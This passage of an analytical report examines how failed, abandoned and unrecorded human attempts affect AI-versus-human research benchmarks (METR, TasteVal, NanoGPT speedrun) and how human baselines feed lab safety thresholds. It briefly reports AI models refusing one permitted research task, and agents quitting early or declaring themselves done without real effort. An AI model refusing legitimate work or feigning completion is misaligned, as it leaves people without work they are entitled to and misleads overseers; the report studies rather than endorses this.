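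Another option is to pool results across tasks by counting how many human attempts the AI beats. This count uses only ranks, so the tasks don't need a common scale and one extreme score can't dominate the total. In *AppSci-Bench*, the AI beat five of the 14 human attempts, tied with one and lost to eight. A system at the median on every task would beat about seven, so this result is unremarkable. A larger study could be more informative. With 24 attempts spread over eight tasks, a system at the median would beat 18 or more only about 1% of the time, whereas it would beat all three people on any given task 12.5% of the time. However, a system could do well on the pooled count while losing badly on one kind of task.

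Finally, researchers can report the range of conclusions consistent with their data. If an AI scores 0.6 and three experts score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the AI is 20% above the median expert, 6% above the mean and 40% below the best. It beats two of the three experts. If those three are a random sample, a 95% interval for the share of experts the AI would beat runs from 9% to 99%.

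## Counting failed, abandoned and missing attempts

Researchers may have no score to publish for some human attempts, because people get stuck, give up halfway, lose a day to a broken machine, or try a task in private and never mention it. How researchers count these attempts can decide whether the humans or the AI score higher.

Two of the ten experts in the running example scored 0. The human mean including them is 0.5 (5.0/10), lower than the AI's mean of 0.6. Excluding them raises the human mean to 0.625 (5.0/8), enough to exceed the AI's.

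| Zeros counted | Human mean | Human median | Share scoring below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.35 | 70% |
| One | 0.56 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.45 | 62.5% |

The AI scores above the median expert in every row, and the best expert's score doesn't change. The winner changes only in the comparison of means.

### Four kinds of failure

Whether researchers should leave out a failed attempt depends on how it failed and on whether they are measuring scores or times. When measuring times, they can treat the attempt as censored, meaning it stopped before success and gives only a lower limit on the time needed.

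| What happened | Give it the starting score | Exclude it | Treat it as censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempt, no progress | Right for scores | Flatters the experts | Right for times |
| Abandoned early | Ignores what more time could have brought | Flatters the experts if the weaker ones quit | Right if quitting is unrelated to the outcome |
| Technical fault | Blames the person for the machine | Right for scores if the fault was random | Right for times if the fault was random |
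| Never recorded | Needs a count of the attempts | Happens by default | Needs the hours worked |

An attempt in which an expert uses all the time allowed and makes no progress should still count in the baseline, because it shows what one expert achieved in that time. It should receive the starting solution's score, since the expert could have submitted that solution unchanged.

On a normalised scale the starting score is 0, so scoring a failure as zero is the same as giving it the starting score. On other scales the two rules can give very different results. A raw loss of 0, for example, would mean a perfect model. On ResearchGym's materials task, the agent averaged 0.17 because its two failed runs counted as 0. If each had received 0.99, the score of the older method that the agent started with, the mean would have been about 0.82. Zero is a reasonable score for an agent that will work unsupervised,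 since it delivered nothing, but it is a poor measure of what a person with the same failed idea would have handed in.

An attempt that somebody abandons early is harder to score. If the expert keeps the best solution so far, more time can only raise the score, so the score when they quit is a lower limit on what they would have reached. Suppose the two experts with zeros had both quit after an hour. The median of all ten would then be between 0.35, if both would still have scored zero with more time, and 0.6, if both would have done well. The AI's 0.6 would match or beat the median in either case. The mean could be 0.5 or higher, so nobody could tell whether the AI had beaten it.

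How to count an attempt that ends in a technical fault depends on who caused the fault. Researchers can exclude or rerun an attempt if a data center loses power, but it is an ordinary failure if the participant's own program uses up the memory and crashes. Random faults interrupt long attempts more often, because there is more time for something to go wrong. A study of working times that simply drops the interrupted attempts will therefore have too large a share of short ones.

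### Working times when some people give up

Suppose five people attempt a task with a clear target. Three succeed, after 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two give up, after 8 and 12 hours. There are at least three reasonable estimates of how long the task takes.

A success-only average leaves out the two who gave up. The geometric mean of the other three times is

$$(4 \times 6 \times 9)^{1/3} = 216^{1/3} = 6 \text{ hours}$$

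Averaging only the successful times discards 20 of the 39 hours that people worked and gives a figure that is too low for the group as a whole. Even if both people who quit had been seconds away from success, the geometric mean of all five times would have been 7.3 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends, keeps the censored attempts. It estimates the share of people who would still be working on the task after $t$ hours if nobody gave up:

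$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which somebody succeeds, $d_i$ is the number of people who succeed at that time, and $n_i$ is the number still working just before $t_i$.

| Hours | Still working just before | What happens | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | One person succeeds | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 6 | 4 | One person succeeds | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
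| 8 | 3 | One person gives up | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2 | One person succeeds | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 12 | 1 | One person gives up | 0.3 |

When someone gives up, the estimated share doesn't fall, but the next step is calculated from fewer people. The median is 9 hours, the first time at which the share is 0.5 or less.

The third answer divides all the hours worked by the number of successes:

$$\frac{4 + 6 + 9 + 8 + 12}{3} = \frac{39}{3} = 13 \text{ hours}$$

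This is how many hours of work a manager would pay for per success when hiring people like these, if the failed attempts produced nothing useful. It is more consistent with the Kaplan–Meier result than it appears, because if people had the same chance of finishing in every hour, an average of 13 hours would imply a median of 13 × ln 2, or 9.0 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that somebody who quits after, say, 8 hours was as likely to finish by any later time as the people still working at that point. If people quit because they can see that they are stuck, this assumption fails and the method underestimates how long the task takes.

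In this example, the median hardly depends on whether the quitters would have succeeded. If neither ever would have, the median would still be 9 hours, when the third of the five people finished. If the first quitter had been about to succeed, it would have been about 8 hours. But early quitters can change the median a lot. If the second quitter had left after 1 hour instead of 12, the estimated share would reach 0.5 after 6 hours, giving a median of 6 hours. If that person left because the task was beyond them and they would never have finished, the median should be 9 hours.

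### How METR turns attempts into task lengths

METR's time horizon depends directly on this choice. Most of the longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues used come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. A human baseliner works towards a target score. Kwa and colleagues drop attempts that miss the target or break the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools. They take the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's length, which is 6 hours in the invented example. If nobody succeeded, they estimate the length by hand.

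AI systems attempt each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each system's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The curve depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$, so horizons scale with task lengths. Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter, which shortens the AI's horizon.

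Many human attempts failed, though the paper gives two counts. Its main text reports 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 succeeded and 49% did not. An appendix reports 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would mean 38% did not succeed. The difference may come from RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach. On a third set of tasks that take under a minute each, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

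Kwa and colleagues dropped failures partly because estimating the chance of success at each working time would take many more attempts per task. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes have nothing to do with AI. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged quitting, because a baseliner who found a task hard could earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to an easier one.

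These are good reasons not to conclude that a task is impossible, but some of them are weak reasons to discard the hours spent on it. Someone interrupted by a phone call after five hours still needed more than five hours to finish. The Kaplan–Meier method handles random interruptions like this well. The payment scheme is a more serious problem for the method, because people who leave when a task looks hard are not a random selection. People without the right expertise arguably don't belong in the reference population, and researchers could exclude them fairly by checking their expertise before the attempt instead of inferring a lack of it from failure.

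Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule shortens task lengths and understates what AI models can do. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where baseliners often succeeded less than half the time. Since only the strongest models do well on long tasks, the rule may also understate how fast AI is improving.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, counting human failures in the same way as AI failures. They expected it to be about eight hours, because they had paid people to spend up to that long on a task, but it was about 1.5 hours (90 minutes). By this measure, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, would already have passed the humans, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. In the time-horizon results, counting every failure therefore probably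 understates the ability of skilled professionals, although dropping the failures makes the baseliners look more reliable than they were.

### What METR has changed since

METR kept the rule through its 2026 updates. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) repeats that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It says that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would raise the estimated task lengths, but doesn't say by how much. It also says that using the ordinary mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

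A change of that size is small compared with the other uncertainty. In the same note, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval does not account for any bias shared by all tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected the curve fitting, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction was unrelated to failed human attempts, and METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still averages only the successful times.

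METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a different rule for other benchmarks, dividing the human time for a task by the human success rate. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, people succeed 72.36% of the time, so each human time is divided by 0.7236 and becomes 38% longer. For a mathematics contest, the estimated success rates run from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the time for the last question becomes ten times as long.

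In the invented example, this rule gives 6/0.6, or 10 hours. That is less than the 13 hours of work per success because the people who failed worked longer, on average, than those who succeeded. If METR applied the rule to its own tasks at the overall success rate, the task lengths would be 1.6 times as long by the appendix's count and almost twice as long by the main text's. METR chose not to, again because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI models.

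An outside critique, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues for comparing AI and human success rates at each task length, even though the human data are imperfect. By this measure, an AI system reaches human level when it is as reliable as people on long tasks, which the critique predicts will happen in roughly 2026 or 2027. This comparison avoids unfairly requiring an AI to succeed half the time on tasks where people don't.

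It also makes the result extremely sensitive to the quality of the human data. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years. But if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same approach gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The human and AI success curves are close together, so a small shift in either one moves the point where they cross by a huge amount. Paying baseliners better would do more to settle the matter than improving the formula.

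### Different rules for people and AI

Comparisons often treat failure more strictly on one side. METR leaves out people who give up on an HCAST task when it calculates the task's length, but an AI that gives up lowers its own success rate. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model, and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16 of them. Counting an AI's early exits as failures is defensible, even though people's are left out, because an AI can't get bored or take a better-paid task.

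On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the mean score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Someone who makes no progress lowers the pass mark if they stay to the end, but is left out of the mean if they leave after three hours. In the ten-expert example, the pass mark would be 0.5 if the two experts with zeros had stayed and 0.625 if they had left. Four of the six AI runs would pass at 0.5, and two would pass at 0.625.

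Kwa and colleagues couldn't run the old model GPT-2 in their setup, so they gave it a score of zero on every RE-Bench and HCAST task. They justify this by pointing out that GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero when it was run on those tasks. They also lost a small number of other AI runs to faults in their own infrastructure, and they don't count those as failures.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn count an AI run that ends below the starting solution as 0 in the performance multiplier, which lowers the model's average. They discard submissions that involve cheating, such as training on the validation data. If that leaves a run with no submissions, they give it the starting score.

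Only the best human attempt at each task enters the expert baseline, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the baseline if another expert does better. If two of three experts had made no progress, the baseline would be the same as if they had finished just behind the winner. TasteVal's multipliers therefore can't show whether AI systems fail more or less often than experts.

Refusals follow a rule that helps the AI. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treat this as missing data. The alternative would have changed the result completely. TasteVal combines tasks with a geometric mean, in which a single zero makes the total zero, so a task on which no run beats the starting solution enters as 0.01. If Opus 5.5's refusal had counted as that kind of failure, its performance multiplier would have been

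$$(1.14^7 \times 0.01)^{1/8} \approx 0.63$$

instead of 1.14. The 0.63 isn't very meaningful either, since a floor of 0.001 would have made it 0.47.

Treating the refusal as missing makes sense in a test of how well a model designs experiments, because declining a task reveals little about that ability. An expert who turns down an invitation to take part doesn't score zero either. A laboratory that wanted the work done, however, would count the refusal as a failure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare all models on the other seven tasks, which avoids having to decide how to score the refusal.

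The setup can also prevent some kinds of failure. TasteVal requires participants to use their whole computing budget, so an AI can't stop after an early success or disappointment. When METR ran AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, it urged them to continue because they often declared themselves finished without trying very hard. METR's human baseliners weren't similarly urged to continue, and their payment scheme encouraged them to stop.

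AppSci-Bench's scoring favors the AI more, because each AI score is the mean of three successful builds and leaves out any that failed. To estimate the average score of a single attempt, a reader would also need to know how many builds failed.

### Failures that nobody recorded

All of these rules require researchers to know that an attempt took place, and in a public contest they usually don't. The list of NanoGPT records contains 82 successes and no failures, although the two contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

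Contributors' answers about six records show that the size of a speedup is a poor guide to the effort behind it. One record cut the training time by 0.7% and took about 25 hours, mostly spent on dead ends. For another, the contributor tried around 30 ideas over about three days of a Christmas break and found one that gave a 3.1% speedup. A third gave a 1.3% speedup and took five hours and about two tries. Altogether, the six records took 142 hours and saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

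Even this leaves out some effort. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about possible improvements. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate is rough, and METR's summary of the interviews describes this kind of background work as "several days".

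Unrecorded hours are hard to estimate from finished code. METR asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record from the code changes and the discussion around them. METR told the model not to mistake a short change for easy work and to allow for dead ends, but its estimates for the six records were still 37% too low in total. For one record, it estimated about 7 hours where the contributor reported 40. METR therefore multiplies the model's estimates by 1.58, but this factor is based on only six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62.

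METR's estimate of human effort leaves out people who tried the speedrun and never set a record, and METR acknowledges that this makes the estimate too low. After the correction, it estimates that the 82 records took about 1,650 hours. If another hundred people each spent two working days on the speedrun without success, that would add 1,600 hours and almost double the total. METR takes some reassurance from the fact that a few contributors account for most of the speedup, since this suggests that there is no large hidden pool of contributors. But this is weak evidence about failed attempts, because people who never set a record have no share of the speedup, however many of them there were and however long they worked.

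The missing hours make people look cheaper than they are. METR compares people and AI by an expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on people starts to yield more improvement than the same spending on an AI agent. It assumes that people need \$2,500 worth of work for each 1% speedup, and it also tried a lower and a higher figure:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
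|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

If unrecorded failures doubled the human cost to \$5,000, both horizons would fall between the last two rows. The AI agents' costs need no such correction, because METR counts everything they spend, including on failed experiments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution in one run, mostly small adjustments to settings, and all of them count towards its budget.

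Outside controlled tests, the bias can instead favor AI. METR notes that reports of AI systems improving on the best known solutions to optimization problems mostly describe successes. A company that announces one such improvement may have run the system once or a thousand times, and readers can't calculate how often it fails without knowing the number of runs.

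## Which human score each claim about AI requires

An AI lab's managers may want to know whether an AI system can do a typical researcher's work, whether it can replace their best people, whether it is the better use of next month's budget, or whether it has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. These questions call for different human scores:

| Claim | Human score that would support it | AI result to compare with it |
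|---|---|---|
| AI can do a typical researcher's work | Median of people who do that job, failures included | An ordinary run |
| AI can replace the best researchers | Usual scores of people chosen in advance for their track record | Usual score over several tasks |
| AI is the better use of a budget | What people achieve at each level of spending | What the AI achieves for the same money |
| AI needs stronger safeguards | What the people whose limited number or speed holds the danger back can do | The best the AI could do with realistic spending |

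### Doing a typical researcher's work

In the ten-expert example, pairing each of the six AI runs with each of the ten experts gives 60 pairs. The AI run scores higher in 38 of them, the expert scores higher in 19, and three are ties. A manager who replaced one randomly chosen expert attempt with one AI run would get a better result 63% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the AI can do what a typical expert does on this task.

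The larger claim that AI can replace a whole department requires a comparison with the mean human score rather than the median. Under the wide lognormal from earlier, the median expert scores 1 but the mean is 1.65. An AI that always scored 1.2 would outperform the typical expert. But if a lab replaced a hundred such experts with a hundred AI runs, and their results added up, its expected total would fall from 165 to 120, because the lab would lose the few very high scorers who account for much of the total.

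A job also includes several kinds of task. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering. TasteVal covers the design and interpretation of experiments but gives every participant the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on METR's 16-factor "messiness" scale, which describes how far a task has the complications of real work. Their tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's older ones. They concede that the factors their tasks lack, such as coordinating with others in real time, are among the most important in research at leading labs.

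Asking colleagues is one way to judge whether AI could do a researcher's whole job, which no benchmark score measures. METR cites a survey from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. These answers are only opinions, and an entry-level researcher is easier to match than a typical one.

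### Replacing the best researchers

There is a simple argument that an AI's score matters only if it beats the best human score, not just the median. Research progress comes mostly from a few people, and their advantage shows on test tasks. An AI that beats the typical participant but not the best one therefore can't replace those few people.

Ten of the 38 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun account for 90% of the speedup. This concentration may overstate how much progress depends on a few people, because part of it reflects who joined early, when speedups took less work. METR estimates that each 1% speedup cost about \$200 of work before record 19 and about \$2,500 afterwards, partly because a newly invented change took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one.

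A person's share of past progress also differs from what a lab would lose without them. If someone else would have imported the same technique a month later, losing the contributor would have delayed it by only a month. The argument depends on people whose contributions others would not soon have made, and a list of records can't identify them.

The best researchers' advantage also probably does not show up in a test score. The Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's weights during training, was invented for the speedrun and later became widely used elsewhere, but the contest credited its inventors only for the seconds it saved there. By contrast, when METR's AI agents found speedups, the contest's maintainer called their changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Two people can therefore achieve the same speedup with contributions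 of very different value, and that value may be what distinguishes an outstanding researcher.

A short task might also end before the experts' advantage appears. TasteVal provides some evidence against this, at least within its budget. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended sooner, and Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit from 10 to 40 GPU-hours. If the experts had started slowly and then pulled ahead, the multiplier should have fallen as the limit rose. But some advantages take months to build up. The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed said that their tools and intuitions improved with experience, while the remaining ideas became harder to find. These effects roughly cancelled out, so their experience presumably helped but didn't show up as faster progress. That kind of experience has little chance to matter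 in a 40-hour test on a new problem.

The best score in a group also depends on luck, so it may not belong to the best person. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of the wide lognormal. The highest scorer of ten experts would typically get about 4.7 on the first task but only about 2.2 on a new one, because only skill carries over. An AI that always scored 3 would fall below that 4.7, but it would beat the same expert on nearly two thirds of new tasks.

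A claim that AI can replace the best researchers requires scores from people whom the organizers chose for their past work, before seeing any test results. Each person should attempt several tasks, and the AI's usual score should be compared with theirs. The highest score from a mixed group of recruits may not reflect how well the best researchers perform, because it can be too high through luck or too low if nobody outstanding took part.

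### Many typical researchers at once

AI may not need to match the best researchers to make large advances. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is computing power for them. Many ordinary attempts could then produce an outstanding result by chance, or many small improvements could add up to a large one.

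How well the first route works depends on how much AI runs differ. Suppose the AI's median score equals the experts' median, and the goal is to match a 99th-percentile expert, who scores 10.2 under the wide lognormal. The table shows how many independent runs would give an even chance of at least one success, and what they would cost at the \$282 that Opus 5.5 spends per TasteVal run:

| Log standard deviation of AI runs | Chance that one run succeeds | Runs for an even chance | Cost |
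|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the experts) | 1% | 69 | \$19,500 |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 720 | \$200,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00016% | 420,000 | \$120 million |

If AI runs differ as much as experts do, a lab could match one of the best people for about the price of two expert attempts. If they differ only half as much, the lab has no realistic chance. The calculation also assumes the lab can tell which run is best, which is easy on a task with a reliable score but hard when a program can't grade the result.

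The second route could work in the speedrun, where improvements accumulate. Since record 19, contestants have cut the training time by another 57%. Eighty-four separate improvements of 1% each would do the same, and none of them would need an exceptional researcher. But the AI runs would have to find different improvements, and copies of one model may keep finding the same ones.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra time lets a researcher learn from one set of results before planning the next, while extra computers only add experiments to each set. A thousand typical researchers starting today can't use what one of them will discover next month. Beating the best is therefore sufficient for rapid progress on tasks like these. Whether it is necessary depends on how varied the AI's attempts are, how easily a lab can check them and how much of the work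 must wait for earlier results.

### Getting more research for the same money

The claim that AI is the better use of a budget requires human scores at several budgets, because the better choice may change with the amount spent. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which compares two curves, one for people and one for an AI agent. Each curve shows how much improvement a given amount of money buys. The horizon is the budget at which the curves cross.

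METR started with the human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun. After correcting its AI judge's low estimates, it put each 1% speedup at about 16 hours of work, or \$2,400 at \$150 an hour, which it rounded to \$2,500. The cost per 1% hardly changed as the training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line. It left out the contributors' computing costs, which totaled only about \$3,000 to \$4,000 per person.

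This line is based on successful contributions, many by people near the top of the contest, so it doesn't describe a typical researcher. Its hourly rate, however, matches a salary of \$300,000 a year, which METR calls a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. A lab that had to pay more for people who can set records would get less for its money than the line suggests.

For the AI curves, METR had six models start from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each model could use 32 GPUs and spend up to \$10,000 over five days, including model and experiment costs. METR then timed each reported improvement at least 40 more times to minimize the effect of lucky timings on the final curves. In these repeat timings, the gains were about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

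If $g(x)$ is the agent's speedup in percent after it has spent $x$ dollars, and people need $c$ dollars for each 1%, the horizon $H$ is the point where

$$H = c \cdot g(H)$$

Dividing a published horizon by $c$ therefore gives the speedup at which the curves cross:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | 0.12% | \$160 | 0.16% |
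| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | 1.32% | \$2,300 | 0.92% |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | 1.44% | \$9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold, from \$1,000 to \$10,000 per 1%, lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. At \$1,000, people overtake the agent almost immediately, before it has found its main improvements. At \$2,500, it has time to find them. Its curve is nearly flat after that, so quadrupling the human cost to \$10,000 lengthens the horizon only a little more than fourfold. The resulting horizon of \$14,400 exceeds the \$10,000 that METR allowed for a run, so it assumes that the agent would stay at about 1.44% with more money. If the agent would have improved further, the horizon would be longer.

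Which model has the longer horizon also depends on the cost of human labor. It is GPT-5.5 if labor is cheap and Opus 4.8 if labor is more expensive. A lab comparing agents for a particular budget should therefore look at the curves, not only at where they cross.

The quality of the improvements also matters, because the maintainer would have accepted only changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes amount to speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could match for \$2,250 and \$1,250 at the middle cost estimate. The horizons for usable improvements therefore can't be longer than that.

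### Where to stop spending on the agent

A horizon of \$3,300 doesn't mean that a lab should spend \$3,300 on the agent before hiring anyone. At that point, the agent has achieved no more than people would have achieved for the same money. The savings come earlier, as an invented agent curve shows:

| Spent on the agent | Speedup | What people would charge for it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$500 | 1.00% | \$2,500 | \$2,000 |
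| \$1,500 | 1.20% | \$3,000 | \$1,500 |
| \$3,300 | 1.32% | \$3,300 | \$0 |

Of these three options, the lab should choose \$500, because the next \$1,000 buys a speedup of 0.2% from the agent but 0.4% from people. METR calls the largest possible saving the agent's "cost saving" and considers it somewhat closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, though harder to estimate.

This assumes that people can continue from where the agent stopped, at the same cost per 1%. METR's "apple-picking" model of research explains why that is plausible. In this model, an agent can make only certain kinds of improvement. It makes those quickly and then gets stuck, but people can still make the rest. The model also explains why a lab can't double its gains by running the agent twice, since the first run has already made most of the improvements the agent can make.

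METR finds the same pattern in two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, where agents outperformed people at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones. In October 2026, however, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost on four TasteVal tasks for which they plot scores against spending. The curves don't cross within the observed budgets, so the model has no defined expenditure horizon on these tasks.

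The human curve in that comparison shows the best expert attempt on each task, while the AI curve shows the median of six runs. The human cost covers only that best attempt, although finding the best of three people means paying all three. Both choices favor the humans, so Opus 5.5's lead is good evidence that it was the better use of money on these four tasks.

TasteVal's result doesn't contradict METR's, because the two tests differed in almost every other way. METR's agents started from a program that people had been improving for nearly two years, while TasteVal's participants started from a weak solution with plenty of easy improvements left. TasteVal also tested newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Opus 5.5 came later still. Both tests observed only small budgets, so neither curve shows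 what \$100,000 would buy.

METR expects the horizon to stop being a useful measure once AI's returns no longer diminish faster than people's. If AI's returns held up this well across all the research that leading labs do, this would count as automated AI research by many definitions. Four tasks with quick, reliable scoring are too few to show that they do.

Few labs choose between people alone and AI alone, so for many budgets the more relevant human curve is the one for people who use AI. If they use it well, that curve should be at least as high as the curves for people alone and AI alone. METR sketches such a curve but has not measured it, and cites an experiment in which people did worse with AI help than without it.

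### Deciding when AI calls for safety measures

A safety threshold sets when a developer should act, so the right human reference depends on what currently prevents the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses different human references for different dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, the threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it concerns help that would let a well-funded team succeed without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. Beating a specialist is the wrong test for known weapons, because an AI could give dangerous help to someone with basic training long before it could beat a specialist.

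What holds back AI research is the speed of the people doing it. The current thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI describe those people in several ways. OpenAI's are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a "High" and a "Critical" level:

| Threshold | What AI must do | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant | A mid-career research engineer |
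| OpenAI, Critical, by ability | Be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A research scientist, not further specified |
| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | Produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | None |
| Anthropic, by substitution | Do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The company's entire research staff |
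| Anthropic, by speed | Double the rate of AI progress, with automation a plausible main cause | None |

Jaffe and Sherburn also list Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks track the automation of AI research. OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing one to classify a model's cybersecurity abilities.

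The High level is the easiest to connect with a benchmark, because its definition refers to a kind of person. A comparison with the median mid-career engineer would be relevant evidence, although the level concerns what the assistant does for OpenAI's researchers, not its score. The word "superhuman" in the Critical level is much harder to apply. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should provide a criterion if it means more than superhuman performance on narrow tasks. In the ten-expert example, the AI's mean is above the median expert's score but a third of the best expert's, so whether it counts as superhuman would depend on which human score is used. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beats the best of about three experts on average, but nobody would call it a superhuman scientist for that alone, because it didn't choose the problems.

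To pass Anthropic's substitution test, an AI must be able to replace the entire staff, including the best researchers, so matching the median human score isn't enough. The cost limit is generous to the AI, since Anthropic counts a cost within a factor of five as competitive. At TasteVal's prices, five times the cost of an expert attempt would pay for about 160 runs of Opus 5.5. A test of whether a model meets this threshold should therefore allow it a budget of that size, because comparing one run with one person could miss a dangerous capability.

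The two speed tests don't need a human score. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the input to research needn't double its output. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1 because readers could have read the original either way.

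Measuring speed directly avoids arguments over which expert to recruit, but the result may come late. OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator". By the time a company has seen several months of fivefold progress, several new model generations may exist. Anthropic partly addresses this by also counting an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

### Strict and lenient alarms

A strong human baseline delays an alarm because AI has to improve more before it beats it. A weak one brings the alarm forward. The size of the difference depends on how fast AI is improving. If a quantity doubles every $D$ months and the strict reference is $r$ times as high as the lenient one, the delay is

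$$D \log_2 r$$

Quadrupling the human reference score delays the alarm by six months if the developer measures computing efficiency and by 29 months if it measures final scores, based on TasteVal's doubling times.

The argument for the lenient baseline is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI gives this reason for its High level, by which it must have made progress on the security and safety research that the Critical level will require. Fast progress would also leave less time to respond if a warning came late. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration could outpace its ability to identify new risks and keep AI under human control.

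The case for the strict baseline is that acting too early can also do harm. Under its framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that stopped because its AI beat two mediocre human participants would be halting development needlessly. Anthropic argues that such a pause could make the world less safe if competitors continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Repeated false alarms would also give people a reason to ignore later warnings.

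These costs can be weighed explicitly. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI has reached the dangerous level, $C$ the cost of a false alarm and $L$ the cost of a missed one. Acting is better on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

The right baseline depends on the precaution being considered as well as the danger. If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, a developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%, but if the two are equally harmful, it should wait until 50%. Extra testing and better security are small burdens compared with the harm they might prevent, so an AI beating the median of a few experts is reason enough to adopt them. Halting development is a far greater burden, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence, such as wins over proven top researchers on several kinds of task.

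OpenAI's two levels roughly follow this pattern. The level that requires stronger security uses an engineer as the reference, and the level that requires a halt uses a superhuman scientist. Anthropic sets one threshold for automated research in its policy but suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

A developer that picks its own human baseline after seeing the results could control when its model counts as crossing a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* therefore calls for independent bodies to make that decision. It notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Setting the human baseline in advance would also help, even without an outside evaluator.

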